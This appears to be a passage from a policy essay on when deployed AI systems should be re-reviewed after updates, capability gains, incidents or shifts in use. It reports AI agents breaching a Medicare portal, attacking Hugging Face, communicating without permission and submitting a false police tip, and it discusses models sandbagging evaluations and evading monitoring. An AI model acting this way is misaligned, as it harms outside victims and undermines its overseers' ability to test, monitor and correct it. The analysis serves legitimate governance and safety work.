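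The drift trigger would fire if the model's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shifted by more than a specified amount, and the provider would then have to update its documentation. The trigger could fire even if the model's abilities stayed the same, for example if the model stopped following a format that a customer's software relied on.

The component trigger would apply when the provider changed part of the system, such as the system prompt, a classifier, a retrieval system, the tools, the routing or the computing budget. The provider would have to log the change and disclose it within a fixed period.

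Only the capability trigger leads directly to a new evaluation. The other two would give customers information they could use to start their own re-reviews. For a hospital, the component trigger may well be the most useful, because the provider knows when it has replaced a filter and can report the change without first measuring its effect. But a provider that adjusted its prompts every day could send hundreds of notices a year, and hospital staff might read them as hastily as IRBs read adverse-event reports.

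The thresholds are illustrative, and Abraham and Bucknall leave open how to calibrate them. They also acknowledge that providers could game the tests. A provider that knew the test prompts could keep the system's answers to them steady while its other answers changed. Changing the tests regularly, or letting qualified outsiders run secret tests, would make this harder but not impossible.

Independent testers may face legal obstacles too. Six of the nine companies have terms that restrict benchmarking, or that restrict competitive use in ways that could discourage benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall therefore propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance.

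### When small changes add up

A threshold can also fail when everyone measures honestly, because the result depends on which earlier version they compare against. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to decide whether each call is urgent, and runs every new version on the same 500 recorded calls. The hospital's rule requires the approval to be reopened if more than 25 decisions (5%) change.

Over a year, the provider and the hospital make six updates between them. Each changes the agent's decision on 12 calls, and for simplicity no decision changes twice.

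| Update | Part changed | Decisions that differ from the last version | Decisions that differ from the approved version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System prompt | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | Safety classifier | 12 | 24 |
| 3 | Retrieval sources | 12 | 36 |
| 4 | Routing | 12 | 48 |
| 5 | Computing budget | 12 | 60 |
| 6 | Weights | 12 | 72 |

The rule triggers a re-review at the third update if the hospital compares each version with the one it approved, but never does if the hospital compares each version with the previous one. Without a re-review, the agent would decide 72 of the 500 calls (about 14%) differently by the end of the year. In practice, some updates would reverse earlier changes. But even if each update changed the decisions on 12 randomly chosen calls, about 34 decisions would differ from the original by the third update, still enough to trigger the rule.

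The agent's overall accuracy might not show any of this. If half the changes in each update were improvements and half were new mistakes, accuracy would stay the same all year, but by the end the agent would be getting 36 calls wrong that the approved version had got right. If most of those calls came from patients with a fever after chemotherapy, the service would probably have become more dangerous. Someone therefore needs to both count and read the calls on which the decision changed.

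The hospital should save the approved agent's decisions at the time of approval, because the provider may later withdraw that version. It should also run the agent on the calls twice, since a language model can give different answers to the same question. The threshold should be well above the difference between the two runs.

The hospital should use a newer version as the baseline for comparison only after a re-review has approved it. This rule will sometimes require reviewing a plainly better version, but that review can usually be short.

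US medical device law applies the same principle in one situation. A company can often get a new device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change control plan, the company must compare its device with the version the FDA originally authorised, without any changes made under the plan.

CERRE suggests that the European Commission's AI Office could consider checking periodically whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial change. CERRE generally wants routine updates to stay outside the rules and warns that such checks would add to companies' work. Its members Apple and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared, though CERRE says the views are the author's own. The suggestion is more persuasive from this source because it would mean extra work for companies like these.

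Small changes are probably hardest to track in systems used only inside AI companies. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper point out that outside customers want stable versions. Providers therefore have a reason to release changes in batches, and reviewers can examine each release. A system that only the company's own staff use may have no such releases. The company can retrain it continuously on internal data, connect it to other systems and make separate versions of it for different teams.

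SB 53 and the RAISE Act require quarterly summaries, but the summaries need not include the underlying test results, so the state may not see the combined effect of many small changes.

Both laws also require large developers to review their risk assessments when they decide to use a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. Staff can gradually come to depend on an experimental model without anyone making a decision that would prompt the review.

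One possible solution is to limit the total computing power that a model can use in operation before the company must assess it. This limit would be fairly easy to verify, and many small uses would count towards it automatically. But as Kwon and Casper acknowledge, it may not track risk closely. A model that summarises thousands of harmless meetings could reach the limit before one that makes a few dangerous changes to the company's security.

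A change to one system can also cause problems in another. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery, and a second uses that score after surgery to decide how readily to raise an alarm about a patient on the ward. If the first system's provider recalibrates the score under an agreed plan, its own system may become more accurate. But the ward alarm may become less reliable, because its provider tested it with the old scores.

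The two systems come from different companies, and neither company has made a substantial modification if each system is judged on its own. The hospital runs both systems, so it is best placed to notice the problem and should test them together whenever either one changes.

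## Review when capabilities rise

Rules about modifications cover changes that the provider or the deployer makes. But a system's capabilities can also rise when neither has changed it, because users get better at drawing them out.

### How a fixed model becomes more capable

Users may find better ways to word their requests. For example, asking a model to reason step by step before it answers (chain-of-thought prompting) can improve its answers to hard questions. A programmer may write software, called scaffolding, that splits a long job into steps, gives the model tools such as a web browser, and feeds the results back to it. Users can also pay for more computing time on each task or let the model try many times.

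Suppose a model finds a working attack on a piece of software in 5% of its attempts, and a user has a program that checks whether each attack works. If the attempts were independent, 50 of them would produce at least one success about 92% of the time (1 − 0.95^50). The real gain would be smaller because models tend to repeat their mistakes, but a tester who allowed one attempt per task and reported 5% would still badly underestimate what a user could do with repeated attempts.

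OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on the most dangerous abilities, treats the abilities that any one-time test draws out of a model as a lower bound on what people may later do with it. An approval that relies on a model being unable to do something can therefore go out of date even if the weights stay the same.

### From a threshold to a review

The largest developers have published safety frameworks for dealing with rising capability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 of them. Most describe capability thresholds, which the developer compares with test results.

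OpenAI has "High" and "Critical" capability thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold for biology and chemistry if it can give meaningful help to someone with basic technical training in creating a known threat. OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before it releases such a model. If a model reaches a Critical threshold, OpenAI must also have strong safeguards in place during development.

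Testing directly whether a novice could make a weapon would be slow and risky, so OpenAI starts with automated tests of related skills, such as troubleshooting laboratory procedures. For each test, it sets in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached the threshold. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for a deeper study by human experts. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

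Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds an earlier warning. Below each "critical capability level", the company sets an alert threshold, which should flag a model that might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. When a model passes the alert threshold, the company examines how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. Most plans involve stronger safeguards, but if the company decides that the model is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable, it may move the alert threshold instead. This is reasonable if the threshold was in the wrong place, but it also lets the company clear a warning that a model has just triggered.

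All of these thresholds concern extreme harm. OpenAI's framework covers events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A nurse triage line is very unlikely to cause harm on that scale, so a hospital can't count on its provider's capability reviews to prompt its own. The hospital needs lower thresholds, based on abilities that matter to its patients. It could, for example, reopen the approval if callers find a way to get dosing advice from an agent that used to pass those questions to a nurse.

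### How much warning a test gives

A developer needs to learn that a model is approaching a threshold early enough to build the safeguards. If the model's score on a test of a dangerous skill rises steadily, the next result must arrive within

(threshold − current score) / growth rate − time needed to build safeguards

Suppose the threshold is 70 points out of 100, the current score is 40, and the score rises by three points a month as users find better methods. The model will reach the threshold in ten months. If the safeguards take four months to build, the developer needs the next test result within six months, so a test that takes two weeks has to start within five and a half.

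The same reasoning gives the alert level. If the developer tests every three months, a model that scores just below the alert level would not be tested again for three months, and the safeguards would then take another four months to build. The alert level must therefore be at least seven months' growth below the threshold of 70, which means no higher than 49. If it allowed only for the time between tests, it would be 61. A model that scored just under 61 could then score just under 70 at the next test, and the developer would have almost no time to build the safeguards.

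This formula is more sensitive to bad estimates than the one for the interval between scheduled reviews. If the score rises by five points a month instead of three, the six months shrink to two. At 7.5 points a month, no time is left, and the developer should already have started work.

Some abilities grow exponentially. METR's time horizons, for instance, have been doubling about every 3.6 months across successive models. At that rate, a developer whose newest model was at a quarter of some threshold on that measure would expect to reach it in two doublings, or 7.2 months, and would need its next result within 3.2 months.

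### When ability jumps

Suppose that two months after the test, someone publishes a scaffold that adds 20 points to the model's score, raising it from 46 to 66. If the score keeps rising three points a month, the model crosses the threshold 3.3 months after the original test instead of ten, and the outcome depends on when the developer finds out about the jump.

| When the developer tests | Safeguards ready | Time above the threshold without them |
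|---|---|---|
| Once, at month 6 | Month 10 | 6.7 months |
| Every three months | Month 7 | 3.7 months |
| As soon as the scaffold appears | Month 6 | 2.7 months |

More frequent testing helps, but even an immediate test leaves a gap of nearly three months, because the safeguards take longer to build than the model takes to cross the threshold. To allow for a jump of 20 points, the developer would have to lower its alert level from 49 to 29. The model was already at 40, so the developer should have begun building the safeguards before the scaffold existed.

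Developers sometimes act before a model reaches a capability threshold. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, OpenAI described how it was strengthening its safeguards, expanding its tests and adding security controls.

If the safeguards still aren't ready, the developer can hold the model back. Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. A pause works well for a model that nobody outside the company has yet, because the delay costs the company money but exposes the public to nothing new. If users have learned to get more out of a model already on the market, a pause doesn't help, and the developer has to restrict or withdraw something that customers depend on.

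### What restarts an assessment

Developers used to rely more on fixed triggers. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required tests every three months. In a review of the first year, Anthropic (2026) reported that one round finished three days late because staff were improving the tests. It lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The policy also called for a "6x scaling buffer", meaning the tests should leave room for a model scaled up sixfold. Tests in one area were not designed to establish that buffer, and Anthropic admitted that its methods couldn't predict one with confidence. In an earlier version of its framework, Google DeepMind said only that it intended to evaluate its most powerful models "regularly".

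Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has replaced the old test interval with regular risk reports, plus extra analysis when a model is much more capable than its predecessors. The table compares this policy with the other two companies' rules. OpenAI's six-monthly check comes from a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties.

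| Developer | Regular date | Event that restarts an assessment | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Risk report every three to six months, covering all public models | Release of a "significantly more capable" model, or a finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any already analysed in public | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | Check every six months on whether to update the report on its most capable models | A new frontier model, a significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing one, or an unexpectedly large gain from a small update | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
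| Google DeepMind | No set interval | A new version with materially greater capabilities, if the gain could undermine the case for accepting its risks | An internal governance body |

The rules differ most for a model that stays the same while its users get better at using it. Anthropic must cover such a model in its next risk report, though the company may group similar models together. Google DeepMind checks for a material change in capability after each round of further training, so this check doesn't apply to an unchanged model. The company also monitors models in use and may test more often if progress is fast, but it has set no deadline for another review. OpenAI watches for new ways to draw out a model's abilities and reassesses its tests "as needed".

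Anthropic also says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed one of its thresholds. This may well be right, given how quickly tests become too easy, but it means that an outsider can't tell from a score whether Anthropic should have acted.

At all three companies, the people who decide work for the developer. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the framework's latest version, welcomes the new, lower capability levels for less severe risks but criticises the continued reliance on internal judgement. Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important information. Anthropic's oversight trust can also request an outside review.

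### The argument over waiting for an event

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores measure what companies promised, which may differ from what they do, and they predate the 2026 versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks.

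Stelling and colleagues argue that thresholds need safety margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. They also object to phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which make it hard for outsiders to predict what a company will do or check whether it kept its word. Both criticisms apply to a review that starts only when the company notices a jump in capabilities, because it has no margin for a jump that nobody notices, and "significantly more capable" lets the company decide how large a jump must be.

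The developers have reasonable arguments for testing in response to events. A full assessment of a model that hasn't changed takes experts' time and may find nothing. A strict deadline can also produce worse tests, as Anthropic found. The old measures of scale have also become less informative. OpenAI noted in 2025 that advances in reasoning could produce new capabilities with less training than before, so a model could become much more capable without triggering a rule based on training compute. The company was also releasing models more often, and wanted automated tests that could keep pace, with occasional deeper studies to check them.

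This approach depends heavily on the quick check that decides whether a model needs a full assessment. Google DeepMind's check covers a model's size, its origins and its scores on general benchmarks, and may include short automated tests of dangerous skills. Without those tests, the company could miss a model that had improved greatly at one dangerous task but hardly at all at anything else, as might happen after further training on biology papers. Running the short tests every time would take little effort compared with a full assessment, and would make the case for waiting for an event before doing a full assessment much stronger.

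### The European standard

Under the EU's code of practice for the most powerful general-purpose models, a provider updates its safety report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the model's risks. OpenAI gives three examples of what could do so: further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident. It carries out a new risk assessment before updating the report.

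"Reasonable grounds" is a lower bar than proof, so a provider shouldn't wait for certainty that a model has crossed a threshold. How easily new evidence undermines a justification depends on what the provider argued. If it argued that its model couldn't plan a cyberattack, one convincing demonstration would be enough to undermine the justification. If it argued that its filters would block such requests, the same demonstration on an unfiltered copy would matter much less, and a way around the filters would matter much more.

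The provider makes this judgement itself. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group helps identify foreseeable conditions under which a justification might no longer hold, and the board of the company's Irish subsidiary oversees risk for EU purposes. Writing the conditions down beforehand is probably the most useful part of the process, because it turns a vague standard into something close to a trigger for review. Publishing them would be even more useful, because outside researchers could then point out when one had occurred.

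OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the code.

The exemption for an upcoming release is hard to defend on safety grounds, because releases can be delayed and customers may keep using the old model long after the new one arrives. The exemption for unchanged capabilities is sensible, but only if somebody has recently tested the model with the best methods available. OpenAI says it may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risks have changed. Neither condition guarantees a new test if users find ways to get more capability from an old model without OpenAI noticing.

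### Whether the tests can be trusted

A capability trigger can fail if the testers don't try hard enough. Anthropic's review of its first year found that some evaluations lacked basic techniques, including chain-of-thought prompting and choosing the best of several attempts. The company thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. But in the earlier example, a test that scored a model at 40 instead of 50 would lead the developer to think it had six months until it needed the next result, when it had less than three.

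OpenAI tests models with the most capable settings, the best available scaffolding and a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests, to get closer to their full ability. Even so, the results are getting harder to interpret. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out confidently was getting harder and was more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised for any model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI has similarly treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence.

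This is a good way to handle doubtful results. It will sometimes lead a company to build safeguards it didn't need, but that mistake is usually much less serious than leaving a dangerous model without them.

A harder problem arises if the model can tell it is being tested. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. Developers also monitor models in use, which could reveal an ability the tests missed, but this monitoring may be getting harder too. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor appear to be weakening in the institute's tests of models before release.

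A model that recognises a test would still have to do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, to avoid setting off a capability trigger. In its lowest tier for the risk of losing control of a model, OpenAI gives the example of a model that can recognise an evaluation if prompted and may subtly underperform when told to. Recognition would also be less worrying if a model suspected a test just as often during ordinary work, because it then couldn't reliably tell the two apart.

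Still, the possibility of sandbagging weakens the evidence from low scores. OpenAI uses some tests to rule out a dangerous capability, which works only if the model does its best. If OpenAI suspects sandbagging, its framework calls for a testing method that overcomes it or a cautious estimate of the highest score the model could have achieved. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among the limitations of its assessment that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that their abilities might change suddenly with scale. These could be worse together, because a model whose abilities had just jumped might also be better at hiding the change.

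Test results are sometimes unavailable. After AI agents acted against real people during one of its cyber tests, the UK institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations while it improved its security. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work. The pause was sensible, but those tests could not have triggered a re-review while it lasted. Any trigger that relies on such tests needs a rule for missing results, such as treating the threshold as crossed once the latest score is more than six months old.

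## Review after an incident

Capability tests check for dangers that somebody has already thought of. An incident can reveal a danger that nobody considered at approval, but only if it leads to a review. For that to happen, someone must notice the incident and tell colleagues who have the power to respond. The organisation then informs the authorities and anyone affected, and decides how widely to look for related problems. Once investigators have established what happened, whoever approved the system can confirm, change or withdraw the approval.

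### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model for internal use, without all the safeguards in its public products. It had asked the model to research spending on skin medicines. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

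| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | Up to 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
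| About 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office and the national cyber security and AI safety bodies | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach only because of a later incident. In July, its agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and OpenAI then searched its earlier training and evaluation runs for other victims. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the search also identified activity on the websites of three other Australian public bodies. Some of this activity was much less serious. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, for example, the agents compromised no system, and the material they downloaded appears to have been public.

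OpenAI took another 29 days to send its email after making its internal record. Calling the agency's head of security would have been quicker than emailing an address for security tips from the public, where nearly 36 hours passed before the daily check.

The email was also wrong, or at least incomplete. It said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the company's public statement 18 days later listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Both accounts said that OpenAI had found no sign of access to patients' records. First reports often contain mistakes, so an organisation shouldn't settle the scope of a review based on a first report alone.

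OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It has since added network restrictions, more monitoring and controls on live internet access. The Australian government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the breach strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027.

### Finding out takes longest

Anthropic took even longer to notice that one of its models had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. On 18 July, while performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form claiming that it might have information about an unsolved murder. WADK's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the "two-month delay" unacceptable, although it was 81 days by their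 own dates. The tip had gone to spam and never reached the homicide investigators.

Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. A reviewer who checked only whether the model had obeyed its instructions might have found nothing wrong, so the instructions needed reviewing too.

In the Hugging Face case, the victim raised the alarm first. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI was unaware of the attack while it was happening. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI realising that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. The delay may have allowed further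 damage, since OpenAI reports that agents compromised some of its own infrastructure between 13 July, when the attack was largely over, and 19 July.

A deliberate search for incidents can miss some. In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three break-ins to outside organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan missed a set of records containing a fourth break-in, which had happened in January. The company came across these records in August while gathering material to share with METR.

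Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. The company found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Searching this widely was sensible because the first search had shown that Anthropic did not know exactly which tests had been connected to the internet. It was possible only because Anthropic had kept the records.

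### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two METR staff and one person from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises. They planned to spend two days there at the end of July, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they spent six. They returned on 5 and 6 August, partly to ask how OpenAI had assembled the data, and again on 15 and 16 August to examine a fuller set.

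The extra visits gave the investigators much better evidence. For the first four days, they had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A later set brought the total to about 1,300, so they would have seen less than a quarter of the transcripts if the investigation had ended on schedule. They eventually concluded that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack.

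The investigators, however, could not question the main model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly, as Charnock and colleagues note. The three of them also couldn't read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they gave much of the work to AI agents, which made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found no specific case of the model lying in its analysis but couldn't rule it out.

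OpenAI decided which dates the investigation covered and excluded its own inquiry and planned remedies from it. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where its report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admits that a worry that companies might stop inviting investigators influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

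That worry is reasonable while such visits are voluntary, but it is also a good reason to agree on the terms before an incident. The investigations that Charnock and colleagues propose after serious incidents would run under access rules already in place, which would save time and give the company less opportunity to choose the scope once it knows what the investigators might find.

An incident triggered the METR and Redwood investigation, but the investigation was only part of a re-review. The investigators' task was to explain the agents' behaviour. They had no say in whether the models should stay in use and did not assess whether the repairs were good enough, so someone else had to make those decisions. Charnock and colleagues recommend making a named senior employee accountable for the response and publishing a list of the recommendations the developer will adopt.

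### Reporting deadlines in Europe and California

Laws on AI incidents mostly require companies to tell an authority what happened. The table gives the deadlines for a first report under the EU's AI Act as adopted in 2024, the EU code of practice for the most powerful general-purpose models, and California's SB 53.

| Rule | Normal deadline | Shorter deadlines | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days | 10 days for a death; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority |
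| EU code of practice | 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 10 days for a death; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The Commission's AI Office |
| California SB 53 | 15 days | 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases |

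The deadlines for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027, when the postponed high-risk rules take effect. The AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the code sets specific deadlines for its signatories.

These periods generally begin when the company learns of the incident, not when it happens, so shorter deadlines can't do much about incidents that companies take months to detect. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach by 12 August, so a 15-day rule would have required it to report by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. A five-day rule would have moved the report up by 24 days. Under either rule, about eight weeks would have passed before OpenAI noticed the breach. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic told the police nine days after it discovered the tip, so a 15-day rule would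 have changed nothing.

The definitions also leave out a lot. SB 53 covers "critical safety incidents", which mostly involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. They also include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The false tip almost certainly falls outside this definition, and the Medicare breach may well fall outside it too. A report to a regulator also doesn't guarantee that the victim finds out.

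SB 53's reporting rule requires a developer to report an incident to California but not to re-review the model, which the developer can go on using unchanged. For high-risk systems, the AI Act also requires the provider to investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. That comes close to a re-review, though the provider would conduct it. Under the EU code of practice, a serious incident can also require a developer to reassess a model if the incident materially undermines the case for accepting the model's risks.

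British law neither requires incident reporting for frontier AI nor provides powers to restrict or halt its deployment. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in November 2026, lists these as separate gaps, and Parliament could easily fix one without the other. If it only required reporting, a regulator would have to rely on persuasion to get a system stopped. A regulator that had the power to stop systems but received no reports would seldom know when to use it.

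### What a clean record proves

An operator may want to skip reviewing a system because it has had no known incidents. How strong a reason this is depends on how many times the system has been used.

Suppose each use has the same small chance r of causing an incident, independently of the others. The chance of no incidents in n uses is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−rn). To find the 95% upper bound on r, we look for the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

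e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and the bound is r ≈ 3/n

If Duke's triage agent handled 30,000 calls with no serious error, the upper bound on its serious error rate would be 1 in 10,000. At 1,000 calls a day, reaching 30,000 would take a month, and the agent could still be making one serious error every ten days on average.

This assumes that the hospital hears about every error. If only a tenth of incidents are reported, the bound becomes 3/(0.1n), or 1 in 1,000. The agent could then make a serious error every day, about 30 in the month, and the hospital would still have a 5% chance of hearing about none of them. Doubling the reporting rate therefore lowers the bound as much as doubling n. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the hospital would need 300 days without a reported serious error if every error were reported. If only one in ten were reported, it would need more than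 eight years, and the provider would almost certainly have replaced the model by then.

One incident in 30,000 fully reported uses raises the bound only from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 6,300. The better reason to investigate a single serious error is that its cause may soon produce more. For example, if the agent misheard the name of a drug, it will probably do so again.

The assumption that uses are independent and alike can also be wrong. A bad update might cause no errors for months and then hundreds in an afternoon, when the weather or a news story changes what callers ask about. A clean record also describes only the system that produced it, so after a material change the hospital can't simply add the old version's calls to the new version's total.

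The operator therefore needs to count uses from the first day, separately for each version and each main type of use. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) use self-driving cars to show why. US federal crash reports don't adjust for how far each company's cars have driven, so a company with more crashes may only have more cars on the road. Researchers could compare Waymo's cars with human drivers because Waymo had the mileage, which in one study was 7.14 million miles without a human driver. Even then, the comparison depended on matching the places and road conditions.

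The choice of denominator matters just as much. Anthropic's first scan found three break-ins among 141,000 records, or one in 47,000. Its wider scan confirmed four among 481 million, or one in 120 million. The second rate is more than 2,500 times lower, mostly because the wider scan included so many tasks that had little to do with hacking. The most relevant denominator would be the number of hacking tests that were connected to the internet by mistake. An organisation that chooses its denominator after an incident will be tempted to pick the larger one.

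### Waiting for harm

The most serious objection to using incidents to trigger reviews is that somebody may have to get hurt first. If the harm is large or irreversible, a review afterwards is a poor substitute for one beforehand. This is a strong reason not to rely on incidents alone for dangerous systems.

The objection is weaker if the trigger also covers near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but didn't. The Philadelphia tip, for example, might have wasted detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person. The police department's spam handling, which Anthropic did not control, prevented this. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports several kinds of unauthorised action that had minimal real-world effect. Anthropic still briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved.

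Near misses can give developers time to act, but they are often harder to detect than accidents because there is no victim to complain. The Medicare breach came about three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had noticed the breach within days and re-examined how its agents could reach outside systems, it might have prevented the larger incident. There may have been earlier warnings too, since OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to communicate with one another without permission since at least May. It isn't clear how much of this the company knew at the time.

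People also have reasons to keep quiet about near misses. The Hugging Face attack has already led to a lawsuit against OpenAI, and a written account of a near miss could become evidence in a later one. METR says it does not want to discourage companies from sharing such information. Some legal protection for prompt, honest reports would probably help, provided it did not also remove liability for the harm itself.

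A duty to report every near miss could overwhelm reviewers with trivial reports, as happened to IRBs. Singer and colleagues say that how California's law works will depend partly on how incident information is sorted. AI can do some of the reading, as it did with Anthropic's 9.2 million records, but METR's experience suggests that people need to check a sample of the results.

Separating single events from patterns can keep the number of re-reviews manageable. Any serious harm should trigger a re-review, as should a near miss in which only luck or another organisation's safeguard prevented serious harm. Staff can log lesser events, group them by cause, and start a re-review when one group grows too large.

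Suppose a hospital normally logs four minor triage errors of one kind each month. If it starts a review whenever a month brings eight or more, chance alone will trigger one about every 20 months. If the true rate doubles, a review will start after a little under two months on average. Raising the threshold to ten would cut false alarms to about one every ten years, but the hospital would take about three and a half months on average to notice the doubling. For errors that could send a cancer patient to the wrong place, the lower threshold seems well worth an unnecessary review every year or two.

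The hospital should adjust the threshold as the number of calls grows, because more calls will produce more reports even if the phone line is no more dangerous. When reports rise, it should also check whether staff have just become better at reporting. It should look into a sudden fall in reports too, because people may have stopped filling in the form.

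## Review when the use changes

A system can become unsafe because people start using it differently, even if no one has modified it or reported an incident. A use trigger is meant to catch such cases.

### Four kinds of shift

The people or data a system deals with may change. *From prediction to practice* follows a hospital model that predicts which patients will miss an MRI appointment. Prostate scans made up 2% to 3% of appointments in the training period, 2015 to 2021, but nearly 10% by the end of the project.

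People may also give a system a new purpose. In May 2025, OpenAI wrote that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. A new purpose needs new evidence even if the system's accuracy hasn't changed. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* gives the hypothetical example of software that predicts how long employees will stay in a job. If an employer treats a short predicted stay as a sign of poor diligence and rejects the applicant, the prediction's accuracy doesn't justify the decision.

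Greater scale or reliance makes each fault more harmful. Duke increased scale when it extended its triage agent from a pilot to all eight locations. In the inspection model, with four times as many users, each hidden problem would do about four times as much harm a year, so the best interval between reviews would halve. Reliance can grow even if the number of calls doesn't. If a hospital employs fewer triage nurses because the agent handles most calls, an outage that was once a nuisance could leave patients with nobody to ask.

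The last kind of shift gives a system more authority to act. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes how a model gains access to the internet, OpenAI's Slack messages and its source code when the company moves it from research to everyday use by staff. OpenAI considers this a large change in risk. Connecting a new tool is also a modification, so a review trigger for modifications may cover it. But authority can also grow without a technical change, as when nurses stop checking the appointments that an agent proposes.

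### What hospitals have measured

The best measurements of these shifts come from medicine, because hospitals often find out later what happened to the patient. In the best-known case, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off software in April 2020 that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) explains that changes in the hospital's patients during the Covid-19 pandemic had caused spurious alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong et al., 2021) reports that the same model's daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, so alerts per patient more than doubled.

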